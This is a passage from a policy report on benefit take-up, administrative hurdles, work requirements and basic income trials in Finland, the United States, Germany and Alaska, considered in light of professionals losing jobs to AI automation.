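Combined with the overall take-up rate of 53% in the same sample, these shares imply that about 35% of eligible families headed by a graduate claimed, compared with 58% of other eligible families. About 39% of eligible families headed by an unemployed person claimed. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from rounded percentages, and some of the unemployed may have lost their jobs too recently to have had time to claim. Even so, self-screening is a poor explanation for low take-up among people with no job.

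Small entitlements explain non-take-up better among people in work than among professionals who lose their jobs. The typical non-claimant was entitled to less than half as much as the typical claimant, and someone with a part-time wage might reasonably decide that £60 a month is not worth the trouble of claiming. But after losing their job, the single British payroll manager in the earlier example would be entitled to about £1,025 a month, including help with rent, and would be in the bottom income group, where take-up is highest.

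In the 2008 data, however, graduates were less likely to claim even after controlling for the size of the entitlement, income, savings and housing. Studies in Britain and Germany found that people who had claimed before were much more likely to claim again, and a French study found higher take-up among people whose neighbours also received benefits. An accountant who has worked for twenty years without claiming, and whose neighbours do not receive benefits, has neither advantage. None of these studies followed professionals who had lost their jobs to automation, and experiments are needed to establish why people fail to claim.

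Savings can also cause people to miss a benefit they become entitled to later. If the single payroll manager has £20,000 in the bank, the £16,000 limit rules out Universal Credit at first. After four months of spending £1,000 a month, the manager reaches the limit and becomes entitled to about £851 a month, but no official writes to say so. A manager who looked up the rules in the first week and concluded that they did not qualify may not look again, and loses more than £800 for each further month of delay.

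Low take-up among better-off people does not seem to be fixed. In 2021, during the pandemic, the gap in take-up between income groups narrowed temporarily after the government raised Universal Credit by £20 a week and relaxed its work-related requirements. Millions of people had also lost work at the same time through no fault of their own, which may have made claiming less embarrassing. A sudden wave of AI job losses could have the same effect. If companies instead cut a few professional jobs at a time over ten years, most of the people affected would have to find out about the benefits system on their own.

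## Experiments with application hurdles: whom they keep out

Take-up statistics show who does not claim a benefit, but not what stopped them. To find out, researchers look for a hurdle that changes for some people but not for similar people, and compare who joins when claiming gets easier or drops out when it gets harder. If the people kept out have little need of the money, the hurdle works as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued it could. If they are as poor as the people who get through, the hurdle saves money through exclusion errors.

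Having to apply at all tends to put off people who are better off than their current income suggests, whereas work requirements remove the poorest recipients most often. Most studies find that these requirements don't get more people into work.

### Information and help with applications

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, describe an experiment with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not on SNAP, although their incomes were probably low enough for SNAP too. In 2016 one randomly chosen group received a letter about their likely eligibility, with a number to call. A second group received nearly the same letter, but their number reached Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit whose staff filled in the form with callers and helped them collect documents. A control group received nothing.

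Within nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help. About 30% of each letter group called, so the help itself must explain the difference between them. Among callers, 60% of those offered help applied, compared with 31% of the others. Officials rejected roughly a quarter of applications in every group, which suggests that the help made people more willing to apply rather than more likely to succeed. Each additional enrolment cost about $20 with the letter alone and $60 with help.

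The people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy than those who enrolled on their own. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, so the payment is a rough measure of need. The average payment was $146 a month in the control group, $115 among those who got only the letter and $101 among those who could get help. The last two averages include people who would have enrolled anyway, and excluding them implies that the additional recipients got only about $80 a month. The additional recipients also tended to be healthier, and more of them spoke English as their main language.

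So far this supports the theory, since the people whom paperwork and lack of information had kept out were less needy than those who got through. But about 70% of the people who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did, so the letters helped the better-off people among those missing out but not the poorer ones.

The theory also assumes that people know what they are turning down. In the lecture slides *Redistribution*, Finkelstein (2025) argues that many people in Pennsylvania did not. Had they judged their chances correctly, not applying would have made sense only if the stigma and annoyance of applying, apart from the time it took, were as bad for them as losing about $3,000. They more likely underestimated what they would get. Some probably forgot, since leaving out a reminder postcard reduced the response by about a fifth.

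Two experiments with the earned income tax credit seem to contradict each other. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, to send new letters to 35,050 people in California. All of them had filed a tax return but ignored a first notice about the credit, leaving $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each. An earlier draft, *Why are Benefits Left on the Table?*, reports that 14% responded to a second mailing in its usual complicated form. A simpler version raised this to 23%, and showing people how much they could receive added another 8 percentage points. According to Finkelstein, the complicated version put off the poorest people most, so this hurdle was a poor way to screen applicants.

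*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with about a million low-income Californians. The experiments varied the content, design, sender and delivery method of messages about the credit. None of these changes had a detectable effect on whether people filed a tax return or claimed the credit.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different amounts left to do. Bhargava and Manoli wrote to people who had already filed a return and needed to complete only one more form. Linos and colleagues wrote to people who generally had not filed, so anyone the message convinced still had to prepare a whole tax return. It is also harder to tell whether people qualify for the credit when they have not reported their income, so some messages may have gone to people with nothing to claim.

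An experiment with student aid supports this explanation. Bettinger and colleagues (2012) studied low-income families whose taxes a commercial firm was preparing. Telling families how much aid they could expect had no effect. When the firm's staff also filled in the aid application on the spot, college enrolment among high-school seniors rose by 8 percentage points, or about a quarter.

Uncertainty about receiving aid can also deter people from applying. At the University of Michigan, about 90% of high-achieving students from poor families would have received free tuition if admitted, even without a guarantee. Researchers told one group of these students about the aid and guaranteed it to another group before they applied. Finkelstein reports that 35% of the control group applied, compared with 43% of those only told about the aid and 63% of those guaranteed it. Only the guarantee increased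 the number who enrolled. The contrast between likely and guaranteed aid resembles the one between a means-tested benefit and a basic income, although a university place is not a cash benefit.

A means test can discourage eligible people from joining a programme. Anders and Rafkin (2024) studied states that raised the income limit for SNAP. For every newly eligible person who joined, about 0.9 people joined who were already eligible. They attribute this mainly to better information. When the limit is low, people well below it may assume that the programme is not for them.

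Popova and colleagues cite research from Austria, where national standards and a simpler application process cut non-take-up of social assistance by more than 40%. Letters usually have a much smaller effect, probably because they leave the application process unchanged. In Spain, an experiment with face-to-face information sessions also raised take-up substantially.

### Office closures and renewals

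Between 2000 and 2014, the US Social Security Administration closed about 125 of its roughly 1,230 local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas whose office had closed with areas whose office closed later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. The declines were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

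Suppose 1,000 people used to apply in an area and 500 succeeded. If a closure then cut applications by 10% and awards by 16%, there would be 100 fewer applications and 80 fewer awards. The closure either put off people with a better than average chance of success or left others without the help they needed to make their case. In both cases, it excluded many people who met the official test.

The trip to the nearest office took only about ten minutes longer by car and 36 minutes longer by public transport. Disability benefits can last for years, so the extra travel is far too small a burden to explain the fall. People may have taken the closure as a sign that the whole process would be difficult. Neighbouring offices also became more crowded.

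Recipients face hurdles after they enroll, because they must periodically prove that they still qualify. Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied SNAP renewals in San Francisco, where recipients had to complete an interview and officials assigned the dates at random. People with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview before the deadline and were less likely to keep the benefit. According to Finkelstein's summary, the people who lost SNAP this way were at least as needy as the average recipient. Of the households that failed to renew, about three-quarters soon enrolled again, so most had presumably still been eligible. Those that enrolled again lost money in the meantime, and officials had to process their new applications.

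Another Californian study suggests the opposite. In 2013, the state began requiring SNAP households to report their circumstances every six months instead of every three. Unrath found that the reform made households over 11% more likely to stay enrolled for at least half a year. Most of the increase came from households that were unlikely to be short of food, so the quarterly report had mostly been keeping out people with less need, roughly as intended.

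When people have to sign up for reminders to renew their benefits, those who sign up are not always those who need reminders. *Mind the Gap* (2023) reports that better-resourced households were somewhat more likely to ask for a reminder, even though they were due smaller benefits and gained less from one.

### Work requirements

*Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) provides the most precise evidence on SNAP's work rules. States suspended the three-month limit for adults without children during the Great Recession and restored it in the 2010s, often in some counties before others. The limit then applied only to people under 50. Cai and colleagues followed childless SNAP recipients in Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey. They measured how the gap between people aged 45 to 49 and those aged 50 to 55 changed in counties that restored the limit, then subtracted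 the change in counties that did not. This removes the effect of anything that happened to one age group everywhere, or to both age groups in one county.

They compare their results with earlier research, including studies of SNAP in Virginia (Gray and colleagues, 2023) and in nine states (Wheaton and colleagues, 2021), and of separate work rules for parents (Cook and East, 2026). They also discuss research on Medicaid in Arkansas (Sommers and colleagues, 2019) and on TANF cash assistance in Alabama (Falk, 2023) and Michigan (Richard and Bart, 2025).

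| Study | Programme and place | Enrolment | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | SNAP, five states | Down 7% | No significant change |
| Gray and colleagues | SNAP, Virginia | Down 37% | No significant change |
| Wheaton and colleagues | SNAP, nine states | Down 18–45% in eight of them | No consistent change |
| Cook and East | SNAP, parents | Down | No improvement |
| Sommers and colleagues | Medicaid, Arkansas | Down | No increase |
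| Falk | TANF, Alabama | More months with neither wages nor cash aid | Up |
| Richard and Bart | TANF, Michigan (harsher sanctions) | Down | Lower in the long run |

The size of the fall in enrolment varies greatly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the rule has less effect where the minimum wage is high, because people there can earn enough for an exemption in fewer hours. Their 7% underestimates the effect on people who were subject to the limit, because their younger group includes some people with exemptions, such as for a disability, whom they could not identify.

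The results for employment are more consistent. In the five states, the share of people with a job fell by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 0.2. Quarterly earnings fell by $15. Neither change can be distinguished from zero, but the employment result is strong evidence against a large gain. For every 1,000 people who faced the rule, it could plausibly have put at most two into work, while about 44 lost SNAP.

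Some studies do find more employment, including two that use surveys of people likely to be on SNAP. Cai and colleagues think those results differ because of whom the surveys covered. Welfare-to-work programmes in the 1990s also generally raised employment, but they coincided with a larger tax credit for low earners and a strong economy. The clearest recent example of a rule that got people into jobs is in Alabama, where families also spent more months with no income from either work or cash aid.

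People with the lowest incomes were the most likely to lose SNAP. Participation fell by 6.5 percentage points among those who had received the maximum payment, compared with 2.2 points among those on smaller payments. Gray and colleagues found the largest losses among people who were homeless and people without earnings. Cai and colleagues found no sign that the people who left were less likely to have had a job in the year before, which we would expect if the rule mainly removed those who could work and chose not to.

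Cai and colleagues also calculate what the rule costs recipients for every dollar it saves the government. The usual method ignores people who leave, on the assumption that they valued the benefit about as much as avoiding the chore. By that method, recipients lose $1.27 per dollar saved, all of it from the burden of complying on those who stay. But some people cannot comply, because no employer or training scheme will give them enough documented hours. Counting the benefits these people lose raises the figure to $2.19. If automation leaves more people looking for jobs that do not exist, more of them will be unable to comply, and the cost per dollar saved will rise further.

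In Arkansas, the hurdle was largely having to report work. The state began enforcing a work requirement in Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a federal court stopped the policy. A survey by Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95% of the people subject to the requirement already met it or should have been exempt. The rule could therefore do little to raise employment, but many people could lose insurance because they had not proved that they met it or were exempt.

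Georgia has run its own Medicaid work requirement since July 2023. Only a few thousand people joined in the first year, far fewer than the state had projected. These figures are weaker evidence about who loses coverage than those from Arkansas, because Georgia extended Medicaid and imposed the requirement at the same time, so nobody there had the coverage before the rule applied.

Cai and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office projection that the work rules in the 2025 budget law will reduce the number of people receiving SNAP by 2.4 million in an average month over the next decade. This enrolment forecast does not show whether anyone will find a job. The rules also cover people aged 55 to 64, who are older than anyone subject to the limit in the five-state study. Older workers who lose an occupation often find it harder to start another, so the rules could have less effect on their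 employment and more on their enrolment.

### The case for making people apply

The best evidence for hurdles comes from a different kind of comparison, between people who received a benefit and eligible people with similar incomes that year who did not. *Self-Targeting in U.S. Transfer Programs* (Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas, 2023) makes this comparison for eight American programmes, including SNAP, TANF and Medicaid. Its data come from a survey that has followed the same families for decades, so they also cover people's spending and their earnings in other years.

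Recipients were worse off than their current income implied. According to Finkelstein, they ranked about 15 percentiles lower in consumption than people with similar incomes who received no benefits. Among people in the lowest fifth by current income, those who spent the least received an average of $3,647 a year in benefits, while those in the top fifth for spending received $557.

Suppose two people each have an income of $10,000 this year. One never earns much more, and the other is a consultant who has savings and is between contracts. A tax office that pays benefits automatically would treat them the same, but if both have to apply, the consultant may not bother. Rafkin and colleagues estimate that, because of this self-selection, the programmes pay 50 to 75% more to the poorest people than automatic payments with the same distribution by income would. They value the gain at about six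 cents per dollar paid out, which generally exceeds the cost of the hurdles.

This is a serious argument against a basic income, because a basic income that the government taxes back from higher earners is itself an automatic payment based on income. The consultant would keep all of it in a year without much work. But the gain is only $60 for every $1,000 of benefit, and an additional hurdle could easily cancel it out.

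*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) found the same kind of selection in an experiment with a cash programme for very poor families in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials screened households automatically, using a formula like those that Hanna and Olken tested. In others, people had to apply first and then face the same formula. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where people had to apply. Better-off families there often knew they would fail the test and did not apply, while automatic screening sometimes passed such families by mistake.

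The researchers made applying harder by placing some application sites farther from the village, but this did not select a poorer group of recipients. A small hurdle had already put off most people with little chance of success.

### Why the results differ

Rafkin and colleagues compare everyone who claims with everyone who does not, while most of the other studies look at the few people who start or stop receiving a benefit because of one change. Suppose 60 of 100 eligible people receive a benefit, and most of the other 40 have savings. Voluntary claiming has then directed the money well. If the local office closes and six of the 60 drop out, those six may be as poor as the 54 who remain. A simple application could therefore improve targeting even if each additional hurdle makes it worse.

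Who is kept out also depends on what applicants have to do. People can weigh the trouble of filling in a form against the money, and someone with good prospects can sensibly decline. Meeting a work requirement takes an employer or a training place as well as willingness, and often a record of the hours. Attending an interview may not be enough if the office has scheduled it just before a deadline.

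Indiana offers a rare comparison of how the same hurdles affect new applicants and existing recipients. In 2007 the state began to replace local caseworkers with call centres and online forms for both groups. Wu and Meyer (2023) found that the new applicants kept out by the change were less needy than average, but the existing recipients it removed were needier, with lower incomes and more disability. This pattern does not always hold, since Unrath found that California's quarterly report mainly removed households that were less likely to go hungry. But existing recipients have already passed one test of need, so fewer of them are comfortable enough to be screened out.

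Finally, the studies measure need in different ways, which matters a great deal for someone who has just lost a good job. The single payroll manager in the earlier example has one of the lowest current incomes in the country as soon as the salary stops. The manager's spending may look comfortable for months while redundancy pay lasts, and their lifetime income still looks high after years without work.

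Under the last of these measures, a system that deters the manager from applying counts as well targeted. That is reasonable if the manager will soon earn a similar salary again, but not if the occupation no longer exists. In the survey that Rafkin and colleagues used, people in the lowest fifth by current income received an average of $3,346 a year if their lifetime income was also in the lowest fifth, and $1,344 if it was in the highest. These averages do not distinguish people whose income fell for only a year from people whose income will stay low for a decade.

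### People who have never claimed

None of these experiments tested hurdles on professionals who had just lost their jobs. The studies of renewals and work requirements could not have, because they start with people who already receive a benefit. Many of those people know the system well. Cholli and Wu (2026) report in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* that half of recipients in the United States are enrolled in two or more programmes.

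The Pennsylvania group most closely resembles displaced workers in its inexperience with SNAP. Fewer than 3% had applied for or received SNAP in the previous ten years, and the offer of help tripled their enrolment. But they were older people who already had Medicaid, so they had dealt with the welfare office before and their incomes were probably stable. A laid-off accountant may need help just as much, or may be able to fill in the forms without it.

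Some evidence suggests that the accountant would cope better than most. Deshpande and Li found that people with little education lost most from office closures, and Finkelstein describes a Dutch study in which people with more education and income made better choices of health insurance. Yet British graduates are less likely than others to claim benefits they are due, perhaps because they believe benefits are for other people rather than because they lack the competence to apply. Experiments have not tested this well. Messages meant to reduce stigma made little difference in the tax-credit study, but this could mean either that stigma does not matter or that a letter cannot reduce it.

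In *Administrative Burdens and Economic Insecurity Among Black, Latino, and White Families*, Parolin, Cross and O'Brien (2023) study what families receive after a member loses a job, using American survey data from 1990 to 2019 rather than an experiment. They find that administrative burdens declined in SNAP but increased in TANF and unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance is the main support for most laid-off professionals, so the system may have become harder for them to use.

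How long people expect to be out of work probably also affects whether they claim. *Poverty and social exclusion* (Bucelli and McKnight, 2022) reviews research which found that job-search conditions and sanctions deter single people without work in Britain from claiming Universal Credit, especially if they are out of work only briefly. Someone who expects a new job within weeks may sensibly not claim. But people whose occupation is disappearing may not realise it at first, and may put off claiming while they wait for an offer that does not come. The single British colleague in the earlier example would lose about £3,000 by claiming three months late.

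A government could find out how common this is fairly easily. In both Britain and the United States, employers often have to notify the authorities before making large redundancies. Officials could send half of the affected workers a letter, offer the other half help with a claim before their last day, and compare how many in each group were receiving support three months later.

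## Trials of unconditional cash: what happens when conditions are removed

Help with a form makes a benefit easier to claim but doesn't remove its tests and duties. To learn what happens without those conditions, researchers need to pay some people unconditionally and compare them with similar people under the ordinary rules.

Most trials of a "basic income" pay people money on top of their existing income. If recipients behave differently, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the lack of conditions or the extra cash. Finland ran the best test of the effect of conditions. In 2017 it replaced 2,000 people's conditional unemployment benefit with a similar amount that had no conditions.

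### Finland: similar money without the conditions

Finns who have worked recently and belong to an unemployment fund get a benefit based on their old wage for up to 400 weekdays. Other jobseekers get a flat minimum, which in 2017 was €697 a month before tax. Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, randomly chose 2,000 of the 175,222 people aged 25 to 58 on this minimum to receive a basic income. The law required them to take part, so the group was not limited to people who liked the idea. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, compared the recipients with those who stayed on the ordinary benefit.

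The basic income was €560 a month, tax-free. For someone without a job, this was about as much as the ordinary benefit after tax. Recipients no longer had to look for work, agree a plan with a counsellor or join a training programme. They also kept the full €560 if they found a job, while the ordinary benefit fell by 50 cents for each euro earned above €300 a month. After tax and lost benefits, the average person would gain €690 from a job that paid €2,000 a month under the ordinary rules, and €1,150 with the basic income.

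Dropping the job-search condition could have led people to work less, and the larger gain from a job could have led them to work more, but neither effect was visible in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49 days, with a margin of error from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. Earnings were almost identical.

The Finns responded surprisingly weakly to the larger gain from working. In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who took full-time jobs. If the Finns had responded as strongly as the Canadians, their employment would have risen by about 25%, more than twice the largest increase that fits the Finnish data. Verho and colleagues suggest that many of the Finns could not get the jobs that would have paid off most. A third had only a basic education, and the gain was largest at wages of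 at least €1,700 a month.

In January 2018 the government began to cut the ordinary unemployment benefit by 4.65% for three months if a claimant had not worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in an employment programme during the previous three months. The cut applied in full to the control group, but for basic income recipients it applied only to any unemployment benefit they claimed on top of the basic income.

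That year recipients worked 6.6 days (8.6%) more than the control group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody can say how much of it came from the basic income. The new rule may have pushed people in the control group into jobs, which would hide part of the basic income's effect, or into training programmes, which would leave them less time for paid work and make the basic income look more effective than it was.

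Recipients could have stopped dealing with the employment office, but most did not. In 2017 about 65% of them agreed an employment plan with a counsellor, compared with 70% of the control group. Recipients spent an average of 97 days in employment programmes, only 11% fewer than the control group. A year into the trial, nearly half still claimed unemployment benefit.

Part of the reason for this was financial. The basic income had no supplement for children, so 42% of recipients were entitled to more under the old rules. They could claim the difference, but only if they stayed registered as jobseekers and met the old conditions. For these parents, the trial removed far fewer conditions than it appeared to. Programmes also paid participants €9 a day for expenses, and sometimes a further supplement. But the child supplement cannot be the whole explanation, because even if all of the 42% agreed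 a plan, about 40% of the other recipients must have done so too.

Verho and colleagues also think that claiming online has become so easy that people do it when they don't need to. That may be true of these recipients, who had spent an average of 286 days on benefits in the year before the trial. But their experience is poor evidence of how an accountant who has never claimed benefits would cope with the same forms.

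Kela surveyed people by telephone near the end of the trial. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. They also reported less mental strain and more trust in other people and in public institutions. Recipients without jobs had little or no extra money, so the removal of conditions could plausibly explain these differences. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered, and Kela had not asked them the same questions before the trial. Contented people may have been more willing to take part.

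A finding about retirement makes the result more believable. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Nobody expects a retired person to look for a job, so a payment without a job-search condition might bring some of the same relief.

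### The American and German trials

OpenResearch, a US non-profit whose backers include Sam Altman, studied a much larger payment. Two charities gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level. The $1,000 payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

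Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients earned and worked less than the control group. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower, or roughly 5%. The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Recipients worked 1.4 fewer hours a week on average, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Incomes in both groups rose during the trial, so the average recipient still earned more than at the start, but less than they would have without the payments.

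The whole household gave up about $3,300 a year in other income but received $11,400 more in payments than a control household, so it was about $8,100 a year better off before tax.

The estimated fall in employment is 2.2 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' records alone. The 3.9-point estimate combines the two. Employers' records miss informal jobs and self-employment, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such work.

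Advocates usually quote the average reduction in working hours. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites a reduction of 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week to challenge the claim that cash makes people unwilling to work. This small average could reflect a few people not working at all rather than everyone working slightly less. If the 3.9% who were out of work because of the payment would otherwise have worked 36 hours a week, they account for the entire reduction.

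The American recipients did not end up in better jobs, although one argument for dropping conditions is that people can wait for a suitable job if nobody forces them to take the first one available. They did wait longer, with spells without work lasting an average of 0.8 months more than the control group's 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, job security, training and treatment at work, and could rule out all but very small improvements. Recipients used much of the extra time for leisure. A companion study found that they nevertheless came to value work more, and thought less well of people who don't work.

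In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid people €1,200 a month for three years from mid-2021. The money came from around 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. More than two million people applied. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who did not get the payment. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had personal incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month at the start. Recipients' only duty was to complete six online surveys.

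Employment was almost the same in both groups. Recipients reported working 1.3 hours less a week, and about 3% seem to have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, but these differences could be due to chance. Lost taxes and social insurance contributions came to about €94 a month per recipient, just under 8% of the payment, but this estimate is also uncertain.

| | Finland | United States | Germany |
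|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 1,000 | 107 |
| Control group | 173,222 | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | €560 | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Length | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Replaced an existing benefit | Yes | No | No |
| Employment | No clear change in first year | Down 3.9 points | No clear change |
| Weekly hours | Not recorded | Down 1.4 | Down 1.3 (not significant) |
| Own income or earnings, per year | No clear change | Down about $1,800 | Down about €650 after tax (not significant) |

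*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German recipients' mental health and satisfaction with life improved significantly. In the American trial, wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group. Both trials gave people a lot of extra money, so neither can show whether the lack of conditions affected how they felt.

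### Why the results on work differ

The results of the American and German trials are not clearly different, although the American trial is often cited as proof that a basic income reduces work and the German one as proof that it does not. The reductions in hours are almost the same, but only the American one is statistically significant, because that trial had nearly ten times as many recipients. The German estimate for employment has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which includes the American fall of 3.9 points. The two employment estimates differ by 3.6 points, and a gap of up to about six could easily arise by chance.

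If the German and American results really differ, the size of the payment is unlikely to be the reason, because the German payment was a larger share of the average recipient's previous income, at about 60%. The kind of job people had is a better explanation. Nearly all the Germans were in work, and many German employees have a legal right to ask for shorter hours. Only 58% of the Americans had a job when the trial began, and low-paid American jobs often have fixed hours, so someone who wants to work a little less may have to quit or wait longer before taking the next job.

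The participants' family circumstances also differed. The Germans lived alone, while a third of the Americans lived with a partner whose wage could help support them. But American participants without children reduced their earnings more than parents did, so a German trial that included families might not have found a larger fall in work.

Results from smaller American pilots are more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in 30 randomised trials. Many pilots paid less than OpenResearch did, or for a shorter time. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, for example, residents received $400 a month for nine months, which gave them little reason to change how much they worked.

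Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes. A serious weakness is that some of the more than 40 pilots it reviews had no randomly chosen control group. In Finland, the share of the control group with a job rose from 8% to 18% in the first year, although they received no basic income. If a pilot had given those people cash and tracked only recipients, the cash would have appeared to more than double employment.

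Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax, which kept an income test but had no work condition. Participants worked less, and women reduced their work more than men. However, mistakes in assigning people to groups, high drop-out rates and misreported incomes make the size of the effect uncertain.

### What happened to other benefits

People who receive unconditional cash can lose means-tested benefits, because the programmes may count the cash as income. Under current American rules, a single person who earns $1,000 a month is below the income limits for SNAP and, in most states, Medicaid. An extra $1,000 a month would put that person above both limits if the programmes counted it. Supplemental Security Income excludes only the first $20 a month of most unearned income, so an extra $1,000 a month would reduce a disabled person's maximum payment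 of $994 to $14, leaving them only $20 better off.

To avoid this, the charities in the OpenResearch trial turned away people in publicly subsidised housing and households where anyone received a federal disability benefit. In Illinois, members of the research team worked with state representatives to pass a law protecting recipients' SNAP, cash assistance, child care support, Medicaid and energy assistance. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance, so some recipients there may have lost SNAP for a time. The average value of benefits fell by about $260 a year, but this estimate is too imprecise to show a real loss.

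According to BIEN, private funding allowed researchers in Germany to design a trial that did not reduce existing benefits. Recipients who lost their jobs could still draw unemployment insurance on the usual terms. They therefore had a basic income on top of a safety net, which is more generous than a basic income that replaces one.

Finland took the opposite approach and deducted the basic income from other benefits. Recipients could still apply for means-tested help with housing and for social assistance, which covers essentials as a last resort. In the first year, they received an average of about €430 less in social assistance than the control group, which averaged €1,344. Recipients who worked lost some of the gain when officials recalculated these benefits. Someone on the basic income who received neither benefit lost 28% of a €2,000 wage to taxes and reduced benefits, compared with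 54% under the ordinary rules. Someone who received both lost 61%, compared with 81%. The basic income let both keep more of their wage, but withdrawal rates stayed steep for people who still needed other support.

A national basic income would require the same choice. If it did not count as income for means-tested benefits, the poorest people would gain the full amount, but taxpayers would fund two systems. Counting it would lower the cost, but the people who already receive the most help would gain the least.

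### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, with no income test or work condition. The amount changes from year to year. In 2019 it was $1,606, or about $134 a month. This is too little to live on, but unlike the trials, the payment is permanent and reaches a whole state.

People still have to claim Alaska's dividend. They normally apply between January and March and declare that they lived in the state throughout the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Anyone who misses the deadline loses that year's payment. The state excludes recent arrivals and some people convicted of crimes. In recent years, around 600,000 people have received the dividend, in a state of roughly 740,000. Alaska uses state funds to replace some federal benefits, such as SNAP, that people lose for a few months because of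 the dividend.

Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared employment in Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Some people probably work less because of the dividend. But Alaskans also spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and Jones and Marinescu suggest that the two effects offset each other. A trial with 1,000 recipients scattered among millions of people cannot detect the second effect.

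Alaska's dividend is about an eighth of the OpenResearch payment, so it is weak evidence about a basic income people could live on. Because only residents receive it, it also gives some people a reason to move to Alaska or stay there, which makes the comparison with other states less exact.

### What the trials could not test

People who know that a payment will end in three years have good reason to keep their jobs. In the American trial, the effect on work grew over time and then shrank a little as the end approached. Bernhard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Germany, where earnings fell furthest behind in the middle of the trial. A permanent payment of the same size could therefore reduce work more.

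The American and German trials used outside money, so recipients and their neighbours paid no extra tax to fund them. Finland's government used public money but left tax rates unchanged, because the tax authority said it could not adapt its systems in time. Verho and colleagues point out that the unchanged rates gave recipients a stronger incentive to work than any realistic national scheme could, because such a scheme would require higher taxes.

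The trials also covered narrow groups. The 45-year-old payroll manager in the earlier example would have been too old for the American and German trials, and having a partner would also have ruled the manager out of the German one. In Finland, a manager who belonged to an unemployment fund would have had to use up more than a year and a half of earnings-related benefit before entering the group from which Kela chose recipients. No trial recruited people who had just lost well-paid jobs. The pandemic payments did reach many of them, but during lockdowns.

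### Whether less work matters when jobs are scarce

All the trials took place in labour markets where people who wanted work had a reasonable chance of finding it. Suppose that in such a market 100 people want work and employers have 100 suitable jobs. If a basic income leads four people to stop looking, four jobs stay empty, and the country loses their output and the tax on their wages.

If AI has left only 90 jobs for 100 recipients who want work, ten are already searching without success. When four of the 100 leave the workforce, any jobs they held go to people who want them more, and six people are left searching instead of ten. Employers can still fill all 90 jobs, so production and tax revenue do not fall.

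Real labour markets fall between these two cases. Some of the people who leave work may be nurses, whom payroll managers searching for work cannot replace. The number of jobs can also change, because employers with fewer applicants may have to raise wages and may respond by automating more of the work. The loss from each person who stops working would still be smaller than in the American trial, as long as some of those searching can do the job.

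Fewer people might also choose to leave their jobs. The effect on work in the OpenResearch trial was larger in Texas, where employment was growing faster than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people may be readier to give up a job when they expect to find another easily. This is only a possible explanation, because the states differ in other ways, including their benefits and living costs. If it is right, workers who see their occupation shrinking would hold on to their jobs, with or without a basic income.

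Job-search conditions also have little effect when jobs are scarce. Finland stopped enforcing them for most participants in its trial with no detectable loss of employment, even while the control group's employment rate was rising.

Whether workers chose to stop working affects their wellbeing. Chan and colleagues find that people who retire voluntarily usually fare well, while involuntary job loss harms mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows as unemployment continues. Unlike a recipient in Texas who turns down a bad job, a payroll manager whose occupation has disappeared did not choose to stop, and cash would not replace the routine, company and standing that came with the job. Chan and colleagues therefore call purely material help such as a basic income "valuable but highly insufficient", and recommend alternatives such as volunteering,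 civic roles and publicly provided jobs.

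## Records of past job losses: what existing transfers replaced

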